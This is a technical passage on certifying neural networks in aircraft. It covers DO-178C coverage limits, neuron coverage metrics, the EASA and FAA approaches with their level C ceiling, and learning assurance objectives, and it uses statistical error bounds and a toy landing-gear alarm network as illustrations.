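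Recording which units were on and which were off gives a better description of what tests have explored, because each combination applies a different formula to the inputs. The tiny network's two units have four combinations, but they are never both on, because unit 1 switches on only below 579 feet with the wheels up and unit 2 never switches on below 1,857 feet. Redman and colleagues discuss a network for avoiding mid-air collisions that has five inputs and 300 hidden units, which could have up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Many of these combinations may be impossible, but finding out which takes a separate analysis. The researchers also cite a network for reading handwritten digits that may have 630,016 such units.

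### Unintended behaviour has no visible location

The alarm at 10,000 feet comes from unit 2, which never switched on during the recorded approaches. Ordinary training adjusts a weight only when it affects the output, so the weights in unit 2 still have the random values they started with.

This looks like extraneous code, which can be removed by pruning. Pruning deletes the weights and units that contribute least to the outputs. Redman and colleagues compare it to removing dead code and report that developers often prune more than 90% of a network with little effect on performance. Here, pruning would delete unit 2 and resolve the alarm.

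Unlike dead code, which can never run, unit 2 runs on every flight. Developers judge how much a unit contributes by running the network on data, and a unit that matters only in a rare emergency would seem to contribute as little as this one. With hand-written code, developers can check the requirements before deleting anything. A large network often has no part that can be deleted to fix a wrong answer, because the error may come from thousands of weights that also produce right answers.

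### Weights as configuration data, or as requirements

One proposed workaround is to class the weights as data. DO-178C allows a parameter data item, a file such as a configuration table that changes what a program does without changing its code. The developer could then certify the dozen lines of code as software and load the weights separately. However, the standard requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues reject the idea because they consider this verification practical for small, simple tables but impossible for a large network.

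One proposal is to treat the trained model as the low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, already lets engineers use an executable diagram as the software's design and write the code from it. A network is made of simple arithmetic, so programmers can write code from it in the same way. The high-level requirements stay in ordinary language, and testers work from them.

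With this approach, Dmitriev and colleagues find that a frozen network can meet every applicable objective at level D. This is mainly because the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at level D, so nobody has to show that the weights are accurate, consistent or traceable.

Those objectives do apply at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) takes the same approach to a network that recognises airport signs, and its title calls the system "DAL C certifiable". But the paper finds no relevant way to measure how well tests cover the requirements contained in the network, and it excludes statement coverage of the network's code because the figure would not be representative.

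Calling the model a requirement creates a deeper problem. Low-level requirements are useful because a person writes them before the code and can check them against what the aircraft needs. If the tiny network is the requirement, a program that matches it is correct even if it sounds the alarm throughout the cruise. Hayhurst described the same problem for testers who work from the code. With the network as the requirement, testing against the high-level requirements has to provide all the protection. That is reasonable when a failure would be minor, but Butler and Finelli showed that such testing can't support the highest grades.

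### Neuron coverage

Another idea is to replace code coverage with a measure that suits networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test has pushed above a chosen threshold. When they compared it with ordinary code coverage on ten randomly chosen inputs, a single input was enough to run all the code. Neuron coverage was much harder to achieve, and a full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks. They took this as a sign that neuron coverage measures thoroughness better, although a measure can be hard to satisfy without being good at finding faults.

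Tests can reach full neuron coverage of the tiny network and still miss the false alarm. If a unit counts as covered once it switches on, the tests at 300 and 1,000 feet cover only unit 1, and looking for an input that turns on unit 2 might well reveal the false alarm. But a test at 2,000 feet with the wheels up also turns on unit 2, and there the alarm correctly stays silent. Tests at 300 and 2,000 feet therefore pass with 100% neuron coverage, even though the alarm falsely sounds from about 2,570 feet upwards.

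Researchers responded with finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of values each unit produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another that counts the units that tests have pushed outside that range. Others imitate modified condition/decision coverage by checking whether a change of sign in one unit independently changes the sign of a unit in the next layer, as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that reports six such measures and tried it on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

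The evidence that these measures predict faults is poor. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between the two. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage could produce a test set that detected fewer defects. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites early experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage and either accuracy or resistance to adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause errors. The dispute has continued with newer measures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one based on how values are distributed within each layer.

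*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* also gives a reason to doubt that a better coverage formula would help. High neuron coverage means that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. A test set can score well because it shares the training set's biases, and the score can't reveal a real-world feature that is missing from both sets. When tests miss part of a hand-written program, engineers can go back to the requirements, but they have no such document to consult for a neuron that no test activated.

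### The industry's own gap analysis

The aviation industry described most of these problems itself. Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell and Thales were among the participants in AFE 87, a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, which is a research cooperative based at Texas A&M University. Redman and colleagues report that the team reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on safety assurance for machine learning. They describe current guidance as "necessary but insufficient". Software that runs a network should still meet the intent of DO-178C, but developers need further evidence about the network itself.

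Redman and colleagues also consider how the problem affects the design of the whole aircraft. Safety assessments rely on duplicate computers mainly to guard against hardware faults, because they assume that development assurance has made the software good enough. If engineers have less confidence in a network than in ordinary code, running copies of it on several computers no longer gives the protection that the assessment assumed. They say that redundancy may need to work differently for such systems.

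AFE 87 recommended that the first networks in service be frozen, and that any network retrained on flight data be certified again before returning to service. It listed 26 points for developers and authorities to consider, and proposed further research on topics such as how to specify the "unspecifiable". A follow-on AVSI project, AFE 89, set out to develop practical methods from those recommendations.

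The standards bodies reached a similar conclusion. SAE International, which publishes aerospace engineering standards, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE published the committee's first document, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, in 2021, and EUROCAE issued it as ER-022. It compares existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems with the way developers build machine learning systems. EUROCAE describes it as the gap analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used.

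Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise several concerns that match the steps above, and another about connecting a network to the rest of the aircraft. Engineers describe a network's performance with probabilities, so the conventional systems that use its outputs have to allow for that uncertainty. For the collision-avoidance or camera systems that manufacturers have in mind, the designers of the conventional systems would need to know how often the network is wrong and in what conditions.

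## Where regulators allow neural networks in aircraft, and where they do not

Before gathering evidence, an applicant has to find out whether the authority will consider a learned component for the intended function. In Europe, this depends mainly on the development assurance level. EASA considers networks trained on labelled examples up to level C, and currently rejects any learned component at level A or B. The FAA works this out with each applicant and prefers to start with functions whose failure would have little effect.

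### Who makes the decision

EASA also sorts learned components by how much they do without a person, using the AI levels in Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| AI level | EASA's name for it | Example on an approach to land |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | An alarm tells the pilot that the wheels are up |
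| 1B | Assistance with decisions and choice of action | The system recommends lowering the wheels or abandoning the landing |
| 2A | Cooperation | The system lowers the wheels itself while the pilot watches and can override it |
| 2B | Collaboration | Pilot and system plan the approach together, and the system can argue for another runway |
| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded by a human | The system flies the approach while someone monitors it remotely |
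| 3B | Advanced automation, unsupervised | The system flies the approach with nobody involved |

At level 1 the pilot makes every decision and takes every action. At level 2 the system can choose and take actions, but the pilot keeps full oversight and remains accountable. A level 3 system has full authority, so EASA expects to need new guidance on who is accountable for the system's actions. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also describes a level 0, for systems that process information in the background without interacting with a user or contributing to a decision.

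The AI level, a number, describes how much authority a system has, and the assurance level, a letter, describes how much harm its failure could cause. An applicant needs both. For example, a display that shows pilots the horizon makes no decisions, so it would be at AI level 1, but a false horizon could cause a crash.

### The ceiling at level C

In Issue 2, EASA states that it will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no item at level A or B. A machine-learning constituent is one or more trained models and the data processing they need, treated as one unit. This limit applies to supervised learning, where the training examples are labelled with the right answers. For unsupervised learning, where an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data, EASA accepts nothing above level D.

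EASA gives two reasons: there is little operating experience with its guidance, and there is no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It also acknowledges that current machine learning may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives.

ED-324/ARP6983 is a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft, written by a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International. As presented in August 2025, its first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, in both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Engineers still assess the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is higher than level C (that is, level A or B). The committee describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security. The committee plans to cover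 other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

The draft standard and EASA's concept paper set different limits for air traffic control. Ground systems are graded by software assurance level (SWAL) and assurance level (AL), with 1 the strictest on both scales. The draft standard allows neural networks at SWAL 2 and AL 3, while Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper excludes both. A supplier of air traffic software could therefore comply with the draft and still have a product that EASA's paper excludes.

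### No lower grade for a small part

Suppose a constituent that finds the runway in a camera image contains a conventional program that sharpens the image, a network that looks for the runway, and another program that discards implausible positions. In ordinary aircraft design, engineers can sometimes give an item a lower assurance level when an independent item guards against its errors. They might therefore propose level C for the whole constituent and level D for the network, because the last program would catch the network's worst mistakes.

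EASA does not allow an item inside a machine-learning constituent to have a lower assurance level than the constituent itself. Otherwise, a team with a level B constituent could try to get around EASA's ceiling on assurance levels by labelling the network inside it level C and arguing that EASA should accept the application.

EASA's wording covers items within the constituent, but Bezzecchi and colleagues read it more broadly, to mean that a network gets no credit merely for being part of a larger system. They report that the FAA took the same position when Collins Aerospace applied for approval of a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. Although the network was a software sub-component, the FAA expected it to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional system.

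### What binds an applicant in Europe

EASA's concept papers are not law, but EASA can make one binding on particular applicants, and it did so before Issue 2 existed. EASA calls Issue 2 a first set of usable objectives and warns that following it doesn't guarantee approval.

EASA issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), also known as SC-AI-01, in response to a proposal to put a neural network into an aircraft system. It is a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing specifications don't adequately cover. EASA judged that its specifications for small aeroplanes didn't adequately cover how to explain a network's outputs or assess ethical questions. The applicant must show compliance with each applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper, published four months earlier, and must plan the development accordingly. EASA didn't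 consult the public on the condition because it had already spent ten weeks consulting on the concept paper.

EASA can also apply a concept paper to a single project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records a contentious point and how the applicant will settle it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has used special conditions and review items in this way for applications from several manufacturers and equipment suppliers.

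EASA is drafting permanent rules because of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the law that gives EASA its powers. EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications based on the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA intends to apply them first to the aviation domains that Article 108 names and hopes to extend them to others. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 2.

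Aviation companies will therefore meet the Act's requirements mainly through EASA's rules. The start date for aviation depends on when EASA finishes its rulemaking, so a change to the Act's general start dates would not by itself determine it.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA's proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that the agency wanted to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A second proposal was due in 2026.

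### What the third concept paper adds

While that consultation was under way, EASA kept extending the concept papers. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covers AI level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions by reasoning over facts and rules written by people. EASA had noted in Issue 2 that aviation's high safety standards were already pushing some applicants towards such knowledge-based methods.

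The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the opening chapters, explains why symbolic AI still needs its own guidance. People write every rule of an ordinary program into the code, whereas in a symbolic system they write the knowledge and a reasoning engine draws inferences from it. The system is therefore partly designed by people, but it isn't traceable in the way DO-178C expects.

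The essay also reports a proposal to loosen the rules. If an applicant can show that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed minimum. If the proposal survives consultation, it might let a function move from level B to level C, the highest level EASA accepts under Issue 2.

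### The American route

The FAA started later. Bezzecchi and colleagues call its approach applications-first and the European one standards-first. The FAA met with industry in 2022 and 2023 and used what it learned in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap is a strategy built on seven principles and doesn't prescribe detailed certification rules.

Under its principles, the FAA wants applicants to work within existing aviation rules and depart from them only where they clearly fall short. It wants to start with narrow, less critical functions, such as level D advice to pilots, and expand as confidence grows. It sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain early experience. It will approve "learned" AI, whose model is frozen, before "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. AI must also meet strong safety criteria, and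 preferably improve on what exists, and industry should write consensus standards.

The seventh principle is to avoid personifying AI and to keep responsibility with the people who design a system. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that applicants will have to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements and that people can understand or oversee those decisions. Showing traceability is hard for a trained network because its weights do not trace to any requirement. An applicant could perhaps trace the network as a whole to a requirement, but that is a weaker link than DO-178C requires at levels A to C.

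For neural networks, the FAA uses issue papers, as it already did for other novel designs. The applicant sends a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA and the applicant then agree on a means of compliance and record it. This lets both sides deal with a real product, but the agreement applies only to that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both authorities to publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI, so that other companies know what to expect.

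They also want each authority to accept the other's findings under the existing US-EU aviation safety agreement. Otherwise a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice, and they think the cost could make some products not worth building. Until the authorities agree, they advise companies to build components that can meet whichever authority's demands are stricter.

### Judging the process or the finished model

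EASA and the FAA both take part in writing ED-324/ARP6983, and both have reservations. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mostly about timing, because it wants the standard ready to support its rulemaking under the AI Act. EASA also insists that the standard keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model used in flight.

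The FAA has described what it wants to see instead. Applicants would write requirements about these characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both inside its operational design domain (the stated conditions it is meant to work in) and outside it;
- expected error in use;
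- a statistical level of confidence in the outputs;
- sensitivity, or how much a change in the input moves the output;
- completeness of the data, which must cover all valid inputs.

Near 500 feet with the wheels up, a 10-foot error in the height reading changes the tiny wheels-up network's score by about 0.04, which is enough to turn the alarm on or off. A sensitivity requirement would make the engineers find this out. The completeness requirement would expose the worse fault, which is that the training recordings stopped at 1,500 feet although valid heights extend up to cruising altitude. A reviewer could see that gap without running a test, but could not check a camera's data set as easily.

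The FAA's objection resembles Littlewood and Strigini's earlier argument that a careful process doesn't demonstrate a low failure rate. But they also showed that testing a finished system can't practically demonstrate a very low failure rate. Three dozen test rigs could demonstrate a level C failure rate in about a year, but they would need about 95 years for level B, where the permitted rate is a hundred times lower. Measurement can provide much of the evidence at level C, but above that an applicant needs some other kind of evidence.

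SAE International and EUROCAE don't accept that they have ignored the product. They call their approach "performance-based", with requirements on performance and data quality set at the level of the whole system. The dispute is over how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

### Where the documents stand

By late 2026 most of the European framework was still in draft.

| Document | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
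|---|---|---|
| SC-AI-01 (April 2022) | Binding where EASA applies it to a project | Final |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024) | None by itself; EASA can invoke it in a project | In use, and the basis for rulemaking |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Draft | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still awaited in September |
| Second NPA | None yet | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
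| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Draft | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Publication target of 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Strategy | Applied through issue papers, project by project |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports on the two proposals and describes EASA as moving towards requirements for particular domains. In August 2025 the standard's drafters were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, still listed the text as a draft in late October 2026. The same programme schedules supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. Once published, the standard would not become an accepted means of compliance until EASA and the FAA each recognised it, as they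 did with DO-178C.

### Is level C the right ceiling?

The testing arithmetic is a good reason to stop at level C, as is the AFE 87 study's concern about relying on duplicate computers that all run the same network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on work done between 2021 and 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

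One can also argue that level C is already too high. The DO-178C objectives for low-level requirements, which Dmitriev and colleagues' network did not have to meet at level D, apply at level C. Learning assurance, the planned activities meant to find and correct errors in data and training, has to replace them, and it has almost no service record. The FAA's preference for starting at level D looks better on this point.

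A ceiling also protects people only if the hazard rating is right. Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight low enough that a learned component with that rating, and no worse one, would have fallen within EASA's ceiling. Many of the networks that companies propose are advisory, so their ratings, like Boeing's, will depend on assumptions about how pilots react to errors. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The draft standard leaves that subject for later.

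One argument that the ceiling is too strict is that it ignores how hard a particular network is to check. The wheels-up network has only two inputs, so a computer could test it at every whole foot up to 50,000 feet, with the wheels up and down, in about 100,000 runs. These tests would find the false alarm. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but EASA's rule would exclude a level B network of this size along with one that has millions of weights. Excluding the wheels-up network would matter little because a one-line program does the job better. Other small networks are more useful. Collins, for example, chose its compact network to replace an algorithm that needed far more computing.

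Refusing to approve a system can also lead to deaths it would have prevented. EASA accepts that some AI systems could improve safety in ways conventional methods cannot, and Rushby credits improved ground proximity warnings with nearly ending one of the deadliest kinds of accident. Regulators have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. The reported one-step reduction would change that, though its value would depend on how convincingly an applicant can show the benefit before the system has flown.

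EASA says it will revisit its limits as experience accumulates. It will learn from networks in service at levels C and D whether developers can carry out learning assurance properly and whether the process finds the errors it should. Demonstrating the failure rates required at levels A and B through service hours alone would take a long time, so raising the limits to those levels will also require new kinds of evidence.

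## Learning assurance: evidence from data, training and testing

Traceability and code coverage provide little evidence about a trained network. EASA therefore asks for learning assurance, in which the applicant provides evidence about the training data and about the network's performance on data not used in training. The applicant must also show that the network installed in the aircraft behaves like the one the engineers trained and tested.

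### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the needs of the aircraft to the code, and the right side runs back up from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of machine-learning avionics, turned the V into a W for neural networks in a ten-month project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), which ended in March 2020. Their example was a visual landing guidance system.

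*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a network that detects other aircraft. This project covered the right half of the W, where engineers move the trained model onto the aircraft's computer, whereas the first had dealt mostly with performance on unseen data.

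EASA built its concept paper around the W-shaped learning assurance process. It labels the objectives DA for planning and requirements, DM for data management, LM for learning and IMP for implementation.

| Stage | What the applicant produces | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements for the constituent, its operational design domain and the quality of its data | DA-02 to DA-09 |
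| Data management | Collected, labelled and checked data, divided into three sets | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Learning management | The model's architecture, training settings, acceptable errors and expected limits on error | LM-01 to LM-04 |
| Training | A trained model and records of its training | LM-05 to LM-07 |
| Learning verification | Results on the test data, including stability and robustness | LM-08 to LM-15 |
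| Implementation | The model as software or hardware for the aircraft | IMP-01 to IMP-05 |
| Verification of the converted model | Evidence that conversion preserved its properties, and test results on the aircraft's computer | IMP-06 to IMP-11 |
| Final check | Confirmation that the data were suitable and the verification complete | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 |

Teams repeat parts of this sequence many times, because a poor test result can send them back to the data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA states the objectives but doesn't specify the tools or methods for meeting them.

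### From requirements to a list of images

For the wheels-up network, the applicant would start with ordinary requirements, such as sounding the alarm below 500 feet. The applicant would then define the operational design domain (ODD) of the constituent (DA-03), which here has two parameters, height and wheel position. If the ODD runs from the ground to 50,000 feet, recordings that stop at 1,500 feet don't cover it.

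The engineers could instead limit the ODD to 1,500 feet. EASA allows an ODD to be narrower than the operational domain, its term for the conditions in which the whole system works. They would then have to specify how the system detects heights outside the ODD (DA-02), and conventional software could ignore the network up there. (Carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, as Werner and colleagues note.)

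Defining the ODD takes more work when the input is a camera image. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, Airbus Defence and Space) describes a hypothetical level D network that finds the receiving aircraft in images from a tanker's refuelling cameras. One system requirement is that the network must work under clear and cloudy skies, which the paper refines into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. The resulting data quality requirement is that each condition make up 25% of the images in most of the data sets. Another requirement is that 30% of the images contain only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both, and 10% no receiving aircraft.

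A reviewer can check these percentages by counting, which links the data to the requirements even though the weights have no such link. But the count is accurate only if the labels are. The Airbus engineers sort images into the four conditions by average brightness, which should separate sunny from cloudy but seems a poor way to tell morning from afternoon.

### Collecting, labelling and checking the data

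EASA expects applicants to identify their data sources (DM-01), check the labels (DM-02) and document how they clean the data (DM-04). They must be able to trace each data set back to its source and reproduce every operation performed on it (DM-07). EASA warns about errors such as gaps in source databases, reliance on a single source, mistakes by annotators, and the use of one camera in development and a different one in service. Cleaning can introduce errors too, because the odd readings an engineer deletes as outliers may be rare events that are especially important for training the network.

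There is often not enough real data. In the refuelling example, flight test videos do not cover the ODD, so the engineers add images from a simulator. EASA accepts synthetic data but would prefer applicants to build the test set from real data and use synthetic data for cases such as flight near the limits of what the aircraft can safely do.

The applicant then divides the data into three sets (DM-06). Engineers use the training data to adjust the weights and the validation data to help choose between candidate models. They do not use the test data until they have chosen a model.

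One of the two most important checks on the data is completeness, which means that the data cover the whole ODD. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each. For the wheels-up network, 500-foot bands up to 50,000 feet and two wheel positions give 200 cells, and the recordings fill at most six of them. This count reveals the fault that full modified condition/decision coverage missed.

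Checking every combination of parameter ranges works less well for a camera. Ten parameters, such as the sun's angle, the rain and the runway's width, each divided into ten ranges, give 10 billion combinations, or cells. At the final check, EASA wants performance results that cover all pairs of parameters (LM-16), which is far easier. Ten parameters make 45 pairs of 100 cells each, or 4,500 cells. Each image fills 45 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen images could fill them all. But a network that fails only when a low sun, a wet runway and a scratched lens occur together could still pass. EASA also acknowledges that nobody can codify all the possible backgrounds in an image.

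Representativeness means that the applicant has sampled the data independently and in the proportions that occur in service. This can conflict with completeness, which needs plenty of examples of rare conditions. Suppose a network makes errors on 0.5% of sunny images and 3% of cloudy ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an average error rate of 1.75%, but the rate would be 2.75% on an aircraft that flies under cloud nine days in ten. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the results if they know how often each condition occurs. According to EASA, getting reliable information about these frequencies is one of the main difficulties.

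EASA commissioned a research project, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, to find practical methods for checks like these. Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of about €1.46 million. They surveyed existing methods, tried the promising ones on toy problems, and then checked the results on complex aviation cases.

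One method, principal component analysis, reduces data with many dimensions to a two- or three-dimensional plot, so people can look for clusters and empty areas. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so a gap in a direction with little variation may not show up. Another method uses entropy, a measure of how much information each sample contains, to find parts of the data set so complex that they probably need more examples. A third compares samples from the training and test sets to see whether the sets are similar.

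According to EASA, the project found that applicants must judge the completeness of their data case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work. It did not produce a score that would settle whether a dataset is complete. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) presents the consortium's conclusions and proposes a general development pipeline for putting the W-shaped process into practice. Relying on expert judgement is reasonable, but two experts could disagree about whether a set of runway images is complete, and EASA has set no threshold to decide between them.

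### How a test result limits the error

Under LM-04 the applicant must provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a statistical limit on how far a model's error on new data can differ from its error on a sample. EASA writes it with two tolerances, ε for the size of the difference and δ for the chance that the limit is wrong:

P(difference < ε) > 1 − δ

The simplest way to get a bound uses the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, applies to a model that the engineers fixed before looking at the test data. With n independent test images, the chance that the observed error is lower than the true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

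true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Suppose a network gets 1% of 10,000 independent test images wrong and the applicant wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The margin added to the measured error is √(2.996 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0122, so the true error is at most about 2.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so the margin is the same for a network of any size.

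Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious limit because it doesn't take into account that errors are rare. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution puts the limit in this example at about 1.2%. The difference is very large for very rare errors. With Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the margin to 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images.

For rare errors, engineers do better to count images without a failure, as in the three-billion-hour sum. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need n correct answers in a row, where:

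(1 − 0.00001)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 300,000

One wrong answer would raise the requirement to about 470,000 images.

An error rate of 1 in 100,000 images is much worse than the 1 in 100,000 flight hours permitted for a major failure. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the network would get one wrong about every three hours. A single error among hundreds of correct outputs may do no harm, but a run of errors could, so the applicant has to show how errors cluster as well as how often they happen.

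### Why bounds from training data are too loose

A bound based on the training error would not require a large extra test set. But training chooses the weights to fit the training data, so the training error tends to be lower than the error on new data. The bound has to account for how flexibly the model can fit arbitrary data.

A common measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can split into two classes in every possible way. The rule "sound the alarm below height h", with h adjustable, has a VC dimension of 1. It can either sound or stay silent at any single height, but given two heights, it can never sound at the higher one and stay silent at the lower one.

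For a family with VC dimension d and n training examples, EASA gives this limit on the gap between training error and true error:

gap < √((d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the one-height rule has a gap of up to 3.6 percentage points, three times the margin from a test set of the same size. For a network with a VC dimension of a million, trained on 10 million images, the formula gives 55 percentage points, so even with no training errors it could be wrong on up to 55% of new images. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion images.

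The formula is this loose because it must hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of data, including one with meaningless labels that the network has memorised. Real images and labels have far more structure. The first CoDANN study looked at such bounds, and EASA concludes from it that the bounds are often too large for large models unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA leaves room for sharper bounds in future, for instance by compressing the model, but until then it points applicants to bounds from the test set. After training, the applicant uses the test data to verify whatever bound it proposed (LM-14).

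### When the assumptions fail

Hoeffding's inequality and the zero-failure sum both assume that the test images are independent and come from the same conditions as the images in service. Video easily violates the independence assumption. Suppose the 10,000 test images are frames from 50 approaches, 200 frames each. Frames from one approach share the same runway, weather and light, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get its neighbours wrong too. If the engineers can claim only that the approaches are independent, they have 50 samples. The margin becomes √(2.996 ÷ 100), or about 17 percentage points, and an observed error of 1% shows only that the true error is below about 18%.

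Neighbouring frames can also leak from training into testing. For safety-related applications, EASA says an independent test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. A team could meet this condition by putting odd-numbered frames in the training set and even-numbered ones in the test set, but the network would then be tested on near copies of its training images. EASA also calls for independent sampling, which should rule this out, but a reviewer would have to look for it. Keeping all the frames from each flight in one set is safer.

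Below 1,500 feet, the wheels-up network is wrong only between 500 and 504 feet with the wheels up, which is at most about 0.25% of readings if they are spread evenly. A test on 10,000 independent readings from approaches in this height range would typically show with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 1.5%. That limit is valid for approaches but not for cruise, where the network is always wrong.

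The second Daedalean project found a similar problem in a real network. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, a network trained to detect aircraft misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose triangular rotor pylon resembles a cone. A test set of similar pictures without cones would not have revealed this.

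Engineers can also spoil a test set by using it too often. If they test 100 models fixed in advance and keep the best, the margin on 10,000 images grows from 1.2 to about 2 percentage points. If they study the failures, improve the training data and test again on the same images, no such simple correction applies, because the new model depends partly on the test set. EASA warns that this kind of iteration may require a new, independent test set. Cima and colleagues correct a "somewhat misleading" phrase on this point in the first CoDANN report and stress that the test set plays no part in the cycle of training and validation.

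### What an average hides

On 10,000 images, an error rate of 1% could mean scattered mistakes or failure on all 100 images that contain snow. EASA sets several objectives meant to find such patterns. The applicant tests the trained model against each of its requirements (LM-10), as DO-178C requires for ordinary software. The applicant also checks that small disturbances to the input, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output anywhere in the ODD (LM-12).

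Robustness tests (LM-13) cover adversarial cases, inputs from outside the ODD, and adverse conditions such as fog. EASA considers mathematical proof of robustness promising, but current methods appear to cover only small regions around particular inputs.

Another objective (LM-11) covers the training method rather than the trained model. Engineers retrain with slightly different data, or with different random starting weights or settings, and see how much the result changes. If two of the resulting networks score equally well but behave very differently in fog, the data probably did not determine what the network should do there.

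### From the trained model to the one that flies

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers with software that isn't suitable for an aircraft. Before installation, they freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the model to a format that the aircraft's computer can run. To save memory, they may also prune the model or store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation).

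Rounding a single constant can change the behaviour of the wheels-up network. Its alarm switches at 500 feet if the engineers set one of its constants to 1.607. If the aircraft's computer stores only two decimal places, the constant becomes 1.61 and the alarm switches at about 498.5 feet. At 499 feet with the wheels up, the alarm would then stay silent, which breaks the requirement. The change affects about one in a thousand readings spread evenly up to 1,500 feet, so the overall error rate would hardly move, but a requirements-based test at 499 feet would catch the fault.

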